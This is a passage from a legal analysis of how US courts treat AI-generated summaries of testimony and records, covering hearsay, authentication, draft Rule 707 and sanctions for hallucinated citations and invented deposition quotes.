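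Rule 612 covers material used to refresh a witness's memory. Lawyers can use almost anything for this, including an inadmissible document, because the evidence is the witness's revived memory and not the document. If the technician reads the summary a year after her deposition, she may remember the morning better. But if the summary wrongly says that she did not inspect the valve, she may assume that she said so in her deposition and repeat the error to the jury, under oath, as her own recollection.

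The rule lets the opposing lawyer inspect a document that a witness consults while testifying, question the witness about it and introduce the parts that relate to her testimony. If she read it before taking the stand, the judge decides whether fairness requires the document to be produced. The company's lawyer could then show the jury both the summary and the transcript and ask where the word "not" came from, so the summary might enter evidence at the request of the party it harms.

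If the summary does not revive the technician's memory, the worker's lawyer cannot simply have her read it to the jury. A separate hearsay exception allows a witness to read out a record of something she has forgotten, but only if she made or adopted it while the events were fresh in her memory, and the technician did neither.

### What authentication would prove

How hard the summary is to authenticate depends on how the worker's lawyer describes it. If the lawyer offers it as the text that a particular product generated from this transcript on a particular day, the person who ran the software can testify to that, but the testimony would not be evidence of whether the technician inspected the valve.

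If a lawyer presents an AI-generated summary as accurate, Rule 901(b)(9) becomes relevant. Under this rule, a party may authenticate an item by describing "a process or system" and showing that it produces an accurate result. For a summarising tool, this might mean testing how often it fabricates or omits material. But good average results would not make a particular sentence accurate if the cited page contradicts it.

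*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, found only 19 federal opinions on authentication under the rule between January 2020 and April 1, 2026. A party relied on the rule to authenticate its evidence in only two of them, and the most common alternative was testimony from someone with knowledge of the item. Six concerned documents that people had made from electronic data, such as exhibits summarising a vehicle's GPS records. The sample doesn't measure how often lawyers use the rule without a dispute, because undisputed exhibits rarely lead to a written opinion.

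The essay also found that some courts confuse authenticity with reliability. To authenticate an item, a party ordinarily needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. But one court found certificates for data from a UPS truck insufficient because they did not address the system's accuracy. A judge who took that approach could exclude an AI summary as unauthenticated, while another might find it authentic and consider its accuracy under other rules.

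After hearing from a panel of AI specialists, the federal committee on evidence rules saw the problem with machine-learning output as one of reliability, not authenticity (Schiltz, 2024, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee has since drafted a Rule 707 on AI output offered without an expert, but the draft is not in force.

### Whether software adds a layer of hearsay

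If the valve summary contains two layers of hearsay, the technician's answer and the account of that answer, each layer must separately qualify for a hearsay exception or exclusion.

The worker may well be able to get the technician's deposition answer admitted. If she is unavailable for trial, her deposition can usually come in as former testimony, because the company had a chance to question her. If she testifies differently at trial, the worker can use her inconsistent deposition answer as proof. And if she had worked for the factory, her answers about her job would generally be admissible against it. But these rules admit her actual answer, "Not that I recall", rather than a summary's paraphrase of it.

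Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the software's account counts as a further statement. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and software is not a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, the Ninth Circuit considered a Google Earth image with a marker that the program had placed automatically from GPS coordinates. The court held that the marker asserted something but was not hearsay, because a machine cannot be a declarant (someone who makes a statement). Concerns about a machine's reliability were a matter of authentication, according to JURIST's *Brain Decoders Create a New Federal Evidence Problem* (2026).

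In *Malia LLC v. State Farm* (2025), a federal judge in Tennessee applied similar reasoning to a wind report generated from storm models, radar data, real-world observations and artificial intelligence. The insurer relied on the report, and the judge rejected a hearsay objection, citing a consensus among the appeals courts that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay. One of the decisions behind that ruling concerned summary logs of fax transmissions. A lawyer could argue from these cases that an AI deposition summary is also machine output, and that the only human statement in it is the technician's.

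The opposing argument is that these machines measured or logged something, whereas a deposition summary repeats what a person said. The internetcases article *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* makes this argument about *Malia* itself. If an AI system rewords factual claims that someone gave it, the output may still be a human statement in a different style. According to the article, judges will probably look at where the content came from and whether the party was trying to get around the hearsay rule.

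Earls (2025), in *State v. Lester*, gave the fullest explanation of why raw machine output falls outside the rule. A man convicted of sexual offences had challenged the prosecution's use of phone records and a spreadsheet that software had filtered to show only his contacts with the victim. A lower court ordered a new trial. North Carolina's Supreme Court, in an opinion by Earls, reversed that decision and sent the case back because the lower court had not properly considered whether a computer had produced the contents of this evidence.

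Earls compared such data to a seismograph's record of an earthquake. The instrument records tremors as they happen, without a person supplying the content, whereas a witness describes past events. Cross-examination is designed to expose human failings such as poor memory and dishonesty, which a seismograph does not have. By that reasoning, a deposition summary looks much closer to testimony than to a phone log, because it describes past events and its content came from a person answering questions. The valve summary also changed the answer, while the phone-record software selected entries without rewording them.

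The plaintiffs in *Jenkins* also argued that their tables were machine-generated. Friot rejected the argument because they had not shown that the underlying data came from a computer without human input, which nobody could show for a deposition.

The argument that software is not a declarant is of limited help to the worker. Even if a judge accepts it, the technician's own words must still satisfy the hearsay rule, so summarizing testimony with software cannot make it admissible. Accepting the argument would also mean, oddly, that a paralegal's mistaken paraphrase is hearsay but the same mistake by software is not, even though the paralegal could answer questions about it. A judge who follows *Lizarraga-Tirado* would therefore need to examine reliability more closely.

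Cases on interpreters offer a possible middle way. The District Court of the Virgin Islands' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* quotes a Fifth Circuit decision for the rule that, except in unusual circumstances, an interpreter is generally treated as a "language conduit" who adds no layer of hearsay. Under the test from the Ninth Circuit's *Nazemian* decision, judges consider who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to distort, the interpreter's skill, and whether the speaker's later actions were consistent with the translation.

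A judge could ask similar questions about a summary, including who chose the software and how they worded the instructions. But interpreters are supposed to convey everything, including hesitation, while a summary has to leave most things out. An interpreter who translated "Not that I recall" as "No" would have made a serious mistake, so the conduit theory would not help get this summary admitted even if courts extended it to software.

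The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment also protects criminal defendants. Earls explained that it covers statements whose main purpose is to establish past events for a prosecution. If the person who made such a statement does not testify, prosecutors can use it only if that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. An AI summary of a police interview would not remove that requirement, because the interviewee's account would still be a human statement.

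### Unsworn statements since December 2026

A change to the hearsay rules that took effect on December 1, 2026 makes the wording of informal summaries more important. It applies when a witness at trial has previously said something inconsistent with their testimony. Under the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A), a lawyer could use the earlier statement as proof of its contents only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, other proceeding or deposition. Otherwise the lawyer could use it only to attack the witness's credibility, and the judge had to tell the jury, if a party asked, not to treat it as proof.

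The amendment removes the oath requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered that it apply to new cases and, "insofar as just and practicable", to pending ones. The committee that proposed it reasoned that the jury can watch the witness explain or deny the earlier statement under cross-examination, and that jurors struggled with the old instruction. The committee approved it eight to one after public comment.

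The change makes little difference to deposition testimony, which already met the old requirement, but a large difference to interviews, phone calls and meetings. Suppose a safety investigator interviewed the technician by video the day after the accident. She gave the same answer, the meeting software wrote the same inaccurate summary, and nobody kept the audio. At trial she testifies that she did inspect the valve. Before December, the worker could have used an inconsistent statement from that interview only to suggest that she was unreliable. Now the worker can also use it to help prove that she never inspected the valve.

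However, the rule still requires a statement by the witness. In the interview, the technician asserted only that she did not remember inspecting the valve. The claim that she did not inspect it comes from the software, and nothing in the amendment makes the software's words hers. The paraphrase also creates much of the inconsistency. "Did not inspect" flatly contradicts her testimony, while "Not that I recall" is compatible with her having inspected the valve and remembered it later, for example after seeing a logbook, although a judge might still find some inconsistency.

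Courts have faced a similar problem with notes by police and federal agents. In *United States v. Greenfield* (2003), a defendant wanted to use an agent's notes characterising a co-conspirator's account. The Second Circuit upheld their exclusion in a summary order, stating that a witness "may not be charged with a third party's characterization" of earlier statements unless the witness has subscribed to it. Nothing showed that the co-conspirator had even reviewed the notes. The same reasoning would exclude an AI summary that the technician had never seen.

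Judge Jack Weinstein was more flexible in a 2008 case about an alleged assault. The two alleged victims would not testify, but the jury had heard their voices on a recording. The defendants wanted to read out parts of FBI interview reports, including one man's admission that he had faked a seizure during the incident. Weinstein's *Order on Use of FBI Reports to Impeach Unavailable Witnesses* allowed them to use short excerpts to attack the men's credibility. He told the jury that such reports were normally inadmissible, partly because they reflected what the agent "thought was being said". He would have refused the same request from the prosecution, whose own agents had written the reports and might have slanted them.

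Temple Law School's *The Prior Statement* (2016) argues that lawyers should be freer to ask about unsigned reports. It would let a lawyer who has a reasonable basis for believing that a witness made a statement ask about it, even if the report's author is not available to confirm it. It cites a 1979 ruling that allowed questions based on unsigned FBI interview reports, provided the witness had a chance to explain or deny the statement. If the witness denies it and the lawyer has no other proof, the matter ends there, because a lawyer's question is not evidence.

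The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The worker's lawyer could probably ask the technician, "Didn't you tell the investigator that you had not inspected the valve?" if the lawyer had reason to trust the summary. A lawyer who knew her actual answer would have no such reason. If the technician denied saying it, the worker would need proof of her words, and the investigator could testify about what she said. The committee behind the amendment saw no special difficulty in proving unrecorded statements and left any problems to judges, who can exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence. But the committee was discussing statements that a witness had made, and a summary can include one that the witness never made.

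A witness can adopt a summary by signing it or confirming that it is correct, which makes it much easier to attribute to her but does not give her knowledge of the facts. *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), an employment case, records that the plaintiff's lawyer used ChatGPT to compare the descriptions of her old job and a new position, and to prepare parts of her sworn declaration comparing them. Because she swore to it, the declaration was her statement, but federal procedure also requires such declarations to rest on personal knowledge. If the technician signed the valve summary without remembering the morning, her signature would not show that she had skipped the inspection.

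### Experts who rely on AI

An expert can rely on a summary that the jury never sees. Rule 703 lets experts use inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. Suppose an engineer hired by the worker reads the AI summary instead of the transcript and concludes that a missed inspection caused the valve to fail. Accident investigators rely on witness accounts, but the worker would find it harder to show that they rely on unchecked paraphrases when a transcript is available. If the summary is otherwise inadmissible, the worker can reveal it to the jury only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

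Under Rule 702, the party offering the opinion must show that it is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The engineer's conclusion depends on a fact that the transcript does not establish, so the company would have a strong objection even if the engineering were sound.

The closest ruling comes from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius Network in 2023. An expert submitted a 172-page report that AI had written at his direction within 72 hours. He testified that a comprehensive human-written report would have taken more than 1,000 hours. Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons for excluding it. The report contained duplicated paragraphs and other errors, and no standards controlled how the AI operated. The expert had not reviewed the underlying sources and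 did not know what his team had done to review or summarise them. That last criticism would apply to an engineer who read only summaries, whether software or junior staff had written them.

The blog argues that judges focus too much on fabricated citations. In its view, the deeper problem is that an expert who repeats an AI system's conclusions is no longer giving an expert opinion. Experts may not simply repeat another expert's conclusions either. The blog would exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate the algorithm, which it considers impossible for most large language models. The rules committee's 2024 discussion suggested a less demanding approach, in which validation studies might be enough without anyone examining the code. That seems workable for summaries, because researchers can compare them with transcripts, but the studies would have to cover depositions as well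 as medical visits.

A New York judge tested an AI system in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust. An expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in calculating damages but could not remember his prompt or explain the program's sources. The judge entered a calculation into Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched the expert's figure. Under New York's *Frye* standard, a method must be generally accepted in its field. The judge decided that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. Language models can also produce different summaries of the same transcript, so a similar test could cause problems for a party that had kept only the most favourable version.

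Accounts of *Weber* differ on how the expert used the chatbot. The Drug & Device Law Blog describes his figures as AI-generated, but Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that he used the chatbot to double-check figures of his own. The difference matters because a federal judge accepted a double-check in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), where an expert on tool design finished his report and then asked ChatGPT how best to attach a tool's head to its handle. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the judge saw "little risk" that this had impaired the expert's judgment. That expert had based his opinion on decades of experience, whereas the judge in *Weber* found the expert's opinion speculative for reasons that went beyond AI. An engineer who read the valve transcript and then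 compared her notes with an AI summary would be in much the same position as the expert in *Ferlito*.

Courts have excluded expert evidence over false citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock submitted a declaration about deepfakes that cited two nonexistent articles. The judge excluded it because the errors had destroyed his credibility, but said that using AI for research was not itself the fault. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), an AI tool used to format a citation in an expert's declaration gave a real article a false title and false authors. The judge struck only the affected paragraph, because a person had found the article and the link worked, but held the error against the rest of the declaration.

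The consequences were worse in *LeDoux v. Outliers* in August 2026. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Tacoma excluded an expert's report over AI-generated citations, then dismissed the plaintiff's claims for lack of sufficient evidence. None of these three rulings concerned an inaccurate summary of testimony. Such a summary is harder to expose than an invented article because the page it cites may be real.

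An expert's instructions to the software can also slant the result. In September 2026, lawyers for victims of a factory explosion in Texas alleged that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported that one of his prompts began, "Show how 3M is 0% at fault". A request to list the evidence that the technician skipped her inspection could distort a summary in the same way, and a reader who saw only the summary would not know about the request.

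Parties who want to challenge an expert's use of AI also need to act promptly. On September 1, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Las Vegas refused to reopen discovery over an expert who had used AI to improve the grammar and sentence structure of a report. The government had known about the AI use for more than two months before asking for more time, according to Mealey's *Government Won't Get More Time To Respond To Expert Who Used AI* (2026).

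## The draft US rule on AI output offered without an expert

When an expert relies on AI, a judge can test the result under Rule 702. That protection is much weaker if a party offers the AI output without an expert. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury which name came up. The officer may know nothing about how the program works, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

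The prosecution might not need the officer to testify, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate from a qualified person to authenticate the output of an electronic process. The certificate would not show that the match is right.

Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. He described this gap in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), after the committee had studied AI evidence for three years. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He says no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A judge could still exclude that testimony as unfairly prejudicial, but the prosecution would not have to prove the software reliable the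 way Rule 702 requires for an expert's methods.

### From publication to postponement

The committee drafted a separate Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which had already changed in 2023 and covers experts of every kind. On June 10, 2025, its parent body, the Standing Committee, voted to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Even then, Furman said, "We don’t know whether this should be ultimately approved".

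The version published in August 2025 applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence if a witness had given it. The judge could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements.

Agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) show that nobody had commented by November 5, 2025. The committee heard witnesses on January 15 and 29, 2026, and eventually received more than 70 written comments. On May 7 it agreed on a redraft but decided not to publish it for a second round of comments. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested that specialists in technology and law first examine the draft and help the committee decide whether a rule was needed at all.

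Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that any version of the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. Federal rulemaking is slow even without a setback. The Standing Committee gave final approval to the hearsay amendment in June 2025, but the amendment did not take effect until December 1, 2026. Rule 707 would need another comment period before it could receive that approval.

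The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15, 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). It does not seem to have published any decision from that meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving toward shelving the AI rules. Rule 707 therefore has no legal force and may never have any, although judges could use its questions when they apply the existing rules.

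The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A challenger would first have to produce enough evidence that generative AI fabricated the item, and the party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

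### The redraft of May 2026

The redraft covers "a product of artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence. It keeps the August version's central test, which is whether Rule 702 would apply if a witness testified to the same thing. If so, the party offering the evidence must establish that it:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on enough information;
3. comes from a method that can be trusted; and
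4. was produced by using that method soundly on the facts of the case.

These conditions come from Rule 702. The redraft adds a presumption that the party needs an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may accept other proof of the last three conditions. The committee's explanatory note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

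Although the draft rule covers AI output offered without an expert, a party would usually need one to persuade the judge that the output is reliable. The expert can do this before trial, and the party may then show the output to the jury without calling the expert.

This leaves the other side with nobody to cross-examine in front of the jury. That side could call its own expert, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. The note also suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

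The party must also give reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. The redraft does not set a number of days. For a long AI summary, reasonable notice would presumably have to include enough time to compare the summary with its source.

The definition of artificial intelligence comes from a 2020 federal statute and covers machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. That describes facial recognition better than it describes a summary. By contrast, the deepfake draft defines generative AI as creating synthetic content and expressly lists text. A lawyer could argue that a summary is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, but the argument would probably fail because the committee's note also refers to drawing inferences from existing data, and a language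 model writes by predicting text.

The note lists questions for judges to consider, several of which would be awkward for a party offering an AI summary. One is what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A party could answer most of this if it kept the source, the instructions, the model's version number and every draft, though it could not guarantee getting the same summary twice. If its vendor deleted the audio and has since replaced the model, the party might be unable to show how the summary was produced.

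Judges would also consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. Error rates from mock medical consultations, for example, would be weak evidence of how accurately a system summarizes a 200-page deposition.

A related question is whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it. The contracts that kept the Veterans Health Administration researchers from interpreting their results vendor by vendor would be a handicap here.

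Under the note, judges should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert can overcome that finding by describing how developers trained the system and pointing to validation studies that found a low error rate. Without that exception, the rule might exclude nearly everything a large language model writes.

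### Whether the rule would cover a summary

A paralegal would need no specialised knowledge to read the valve transcript and tell the jury what was in it, so Rule 702 would not apply to that testimony. An AI digest of the same transcript would therefore probably fall outside Rule 707, even though it changed "Not that I recall" to "did not inspect". The committee was trying to stop parties from replacing experts with software, not to address the misreporting of witnesses.

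The draft rule is more likely to cover a medical chronology, a list of events from a patient's chart in date order that lawyers use in injury and malpractice cases. Suppose a man's kidneys fail after an infection, he sues the hospital, and his lawyer uses an AI tool to turn 900 pages of records into a chronology.

| Sentence in the AI document | The same content from a human witness | Would draft Rule 707 apply? |
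|---|---|---|
| "Witness did not inspect the valve." | Ordinary account of a transcript | Probably not |
| "Antibiotics started six hours after first recorded fever." | Ordinary comparison of two chart entries | Probably not |
| "Antibiotics started too late." | Medical opinion about proper care | Yes |
| "The delay caused the kidney failure." | Medical opinion about causation | Yes |

To get the last two sentences admitted under Rule 707, the man's lawyer would ordinarily need someone who could explain how the AI system reliably produced them. Few doctors could do that. It would be simpler to have a doctor review the chart and give an opinion about the delay. Rule 702 would then govern that testimony, and Rule 707 would not apply.

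The lawyer might instead delete the two opinions and offer the rest of the chronology. But a list of accurate entries can still suggest a cause. If it gives the times of the fever, the antibiotics and the kidney failure but omits abnormal kidney tests from the previous year, jurors may well conclude that the delay was to blame. The hospital could argue that choosing the relevant entries from 900 pages takes medical knowledge, so the selection amounts to expert opinion. This argument is reasonable, but the redraft does not settle it. The hospital might do better to use Rule 1006, which gives it access to the underlying records, and show the jury the missing tests.

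The redraft's title also limits the rule to evidence "presented at trial". If a lawyer uses an AI summary to value a claim, or a judge uses one to prepare for a hearing, nobody has offered the summary as evidence, so Rule 707 would not apply.

### The arguments over adopting it

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association were among many commenters who wanted a rule soon. According to Furman's report, their main reason was that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A defendant in those cases may face prison partly because of a match that no witness can explain.

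A few commenters thought the committee should wait because there was not yet a problem to solve. The hearing witness searched for cases on generative AI and found none, which supports their view. But the two sides may be describing different technologies, since a facial recognition match need not involve generative AI. The case for acting now is therefore stronger for police software than for summaries.

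Some critics shared the committee's aim but thought the August text would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise and limited government, argued in a press release that the text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. The worry is presumably that if a rule sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert, parties will conclude that offering it that way is acceptable.

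Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected this kind of objection in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, writing that "the status quo already allows this." Roth seems to be right, because the draft would add conditions where few now exist. The presumption in favour of an expert, which came later, weakens the objection further.

The American Association for Justice (2026), a national bar association, also filed a comment. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it argued that the rule was too broad and could impose a stricter test on evidence that courts routinely admit, such as geolocation data and surveillance footage. Most commenters agreed that "machine-generated" covered too much.

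The redraft only partly solves this problem. It no longer covers footage from an ordinary camera, but it might cover software that labels the people in the footage. It also drops the August version's exemption for "simple scientific instruments" and exempts only facts that a judge may accept without proof. Roth had suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions", which looks more precise because it would include a statement such as "the delay caused the kidney failure" but not raw footage.

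Proskauer also describes a concern about cost, because parties would have to hire expensive technical experts to analyse complex systems. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, raised a broader version of this concern before the October meeting. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* questioned whether the drafts were necessary and how they could remain workable for litigants and companies as the technology changes. The expense might be justified for a facial recognition match that could decide a case, but rarely for a summary, because reading the source to the jury would cost less than hiring an expert to defend the software.

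According to Proskauer, the Justice Department took the position that Rule 702 already covers this evidence. If judges agreed, Rule 707 would be redundant. But Rule 702 is written for a witness who testifies as an expert, and the committee thought it did not clearly apply when no expert testified.

Other critics disliked borrowing from Rule 702 at all. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, objected that judges would have to become experts on the reliability of training data. A witness whose testimony U.S. Courts published wanted standards written for machines, so that readers would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The drawback of separate standards is that the same AI output would face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

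### Treating AI output as hearsay

In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review, Bellin proposes that courts treat AI statements as hearsay rather than compare AI to an expert witness. Courts would then treat an AI system's claim much like a claim by a person who never comes to court. This would depart from the appeals court rulings on machine output.

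For summaries, the change would matter more than Rule 707. The hearsay rule applies whether or not a statement requires expertise, so it would cover a plain summary of testimony as well as a medical opinion. The valve summary would clearly contain two layers of hearsay, and software would no longer have an odd advantage over a paralegal who makes the same mistake.

Some summaries might still be admitted. If the factory's managers had approved an AI summary of their own meeting, the worker could argue that they had adopted it as the company's statement. A business that automatically summarises every meeting might invoke the exception for routine business records, though the other side could argue that the summaries were untrustworthy. The catch-all exception for reliable hearsay would rarely apply, because it requires evidence more probative than anything else the party could reasonably obtain,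 and a transcript or recording would usually be more probative than a summary.

Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit for AI because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But nobody can cross-examine an absent witness either, and courts usually exclude what that witness said. A stronger objection is that a party can often bring an absent person to court but can never do so with software. Treating AI output as hearsay could therefore exclude even accurate, well-tested output, whereas Rule 707 would let a party prove that the output was reliable.

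This would be a serious drawback for evidence such as an image comparison, where the software may detect patterns that no witness could describe. It matters much less for a summary of testimony, because the party can usually offer the testimony itself. Bellin's approach therefore suits summaries better than Rule 707 does, even if it may be too strict for other AI evidence.

*Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, would reject both comparisons. It argues that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion, only machine-generated information. That seems plausible for a sensor reading but less so for a sentence presented as an account of what a witness said under oath.

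State courts apply their own evidence rules, and according to Bellin's abstract, the states have been unable to agree on a solution. New York's disclosure requirement in *Matter of Weber*, for example, came from one judge's decision, not a statewide rule. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was expected in November 2026.

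## Sanctions for invented testimony and misdescribed records

An AI summary is more likely to reach a judge through a lawyer's brief or a sworn declaration than as an exhibit at trial. If nobody has checked the summary, an error in it becomes a false statement to the court by whoever signed the document. Judges can punish such statements, and have often done so when lawyers relied on AI. Most of these rulings concern invented court decisions or invented quotations from decisions, but a few concern invented facts, such as testimony that no witness gave.

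### Why invented facts are harder to catch

Invented case law became notorious in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The nonprofit Free Law Project now runs a free public tool for looking up citations, and developers can use its software to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million others, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The lookup shows only that a case exists, so someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

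Nothing comparable exists for testimony. Under Rule 5(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, parties must not file deposition transcripts until they use them in the case or the judge orders it, and lawyers then usually attach only the pages they rely on. The court reporter and the parties hold the rest. Suppose the worker's lawyer in the valve case invents a quote from the technician, "I never went near that valve," and cites page 112. The judge could spot the invention in a minute by reading that page, but if the lawyer has not attached it, the judge has to ask for it, and a specific page number makes asking seem unnecessary.

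That leaves the opposing side to catch the invented testimony, which is less likely if it has no lawyer, or if the case has sixty depositions and both sides work from summaries. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* describes a Mississippi case in which Judge Sharion Aycock reviewed briefs from both parties and could not find some of the authorities they cited. She could discover this herself because court decisions are public. If both sides had invented testimony instead, she would have needed the transcripts to discover it.

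New verification rules may also fail to cover invented testimony. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring court filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could truthfully make that statement about a brief whose deposition quotations were all fictitious.

### *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*

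On December 30, 2025, Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued the clearest ruling on invented testimony. Dr. Pauliah was suing the University of Mississippi Medical Center and others. The defendants asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. To defeat such a request, a plaintiff has to point to evidence of such a dispute, and a single damaging admission by a defendant's employee can be enough.

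Pauliah's side filed a declaration that seemed to supply such evidence. It ran to more than 40 single-spaced pages and quoted depositions of the defendant's employees, with page and line numbers. The defence lawyers could not find the quoted passages in the transcripts, according to Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts*. Other parts of the declaration misdescribed real testimony. Pauliah's lawyer, Mr. Begley, had used some of the invented material to argue that the case needed a trial.

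Reeves held a hearing under Rule 56(h), which covers declarations that a party submits in bad faith during summary judgment. Pauliah and Begley, who no longer represented him, largely blamed each other. Begley estimated that each had drafted about half of the declaration. Pauliah claimed to have written only two or three paragraphs, which Reeves called "preposterous". After some questioning, Pauliah admitted that he had used generative AI for at least part of the declaration and had not reviewed it before signing.

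Reeves held both men responsible. Pauliah had sworn to a document without reading it. Begley accepted that he had a duty to review whatever his client prepared. He had taken the depositions himself and had copies of the transcripts, and Reeves found his failure to notice the invented testimony "hard to fathom".

Reeves observed that earlier rulings had dealt largely or entirely with invented law, whereas here someone had apparently used AI "to hallucinate the facts". eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case* quotes Reeves explaining that the timing made this dangerous, because a judge considering summary judgment has to decide whether the evidence shows a real dispute. Invented evidence can corrupt that decision and force the defendants into a trial over a dispute that does not exist.

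Reeves ordered Begley to pay the opposing lawyers $4,000 and attend at least three hours of training on AI-generated false citations. Pauliah had to pay them $1,000. Reeves had already granted summary judgment to the defendants despite the invented testimony, according to a summary of the ruling in *AI sanction cases archive* (2025).

Exterro reports that Pauliah admitted using AI to summarise the depositions, and eDiscovery Today understands the ruling the same way, but the judge's quoted words refer only to drafting. Which account is right affects the likely cause of the error, because a chatbot could produce quotations with plausible page numbers without ever receiving the transcripts. Responsibility is the same under both accounts, since anyone who checked the cited lines in the transcripts would have found the problem.

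### The judge's power to punish

Federal judges have several overlapping powers to sanction false statements in court papers. These powers differ in which documents they cover and how much fault the judge must find.

| Power | What it covers | Fault required | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rule 11 | Signed papers in federal trial courts | Failure to make a reasonable inquiry | Whatever is enough to deter, including fines and training |
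| Civil Rule 56(h) | Affidavits and declarations on summary judgment | Bad faith, or a purpose only to delay | The other side's expenses, contempt and other sanctions |
| Appellate Rule 38 | Frivolous appeals | Carelessness can be enough | Legal fees, and single or double costs |
| Inherent power | Conduct throughout the litigation | Bad faith or something equivalent | Fines, fees, disqualification and exclusion of evidence |

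Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its factual claims are, or are likely to be, supported by evidence and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry under the circumstances before signing, so a lawyer who honestly believed a false summary can still violate the rule by not checking it. An opponent seeking sanctions must normally give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief, but a judge can act without that delay by ordering the signer to explain.

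Rule 11 also bars judges from fining a client who has a lawyer for the lawyer's baseless legal arguments, presumably because most clients cannot judge them. This protection does not cover false factual claims, and a client often knows the facts better than the lawyer does. AI summaries are therefore riskier for clients than AI legal research, particularly if clients put their own transcripts or medical records into a chatbot and pass on the results.

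Several people can be responsible for one document. In a case involving the company Lexos, the District of Kansas ordered every lawyer named in the signature blocks of two filings to explain why they should not be sanctioned for unchecked AI citations. In Aycock's case, two out-of-state lawyers used AI without the knowledge of the local lawyers working with them. The local lawyers signed the briefs without reviewing them, and each had to pay $1,000. A lawyer who signs a brief built on a colleague's AI summary takes the same risk.

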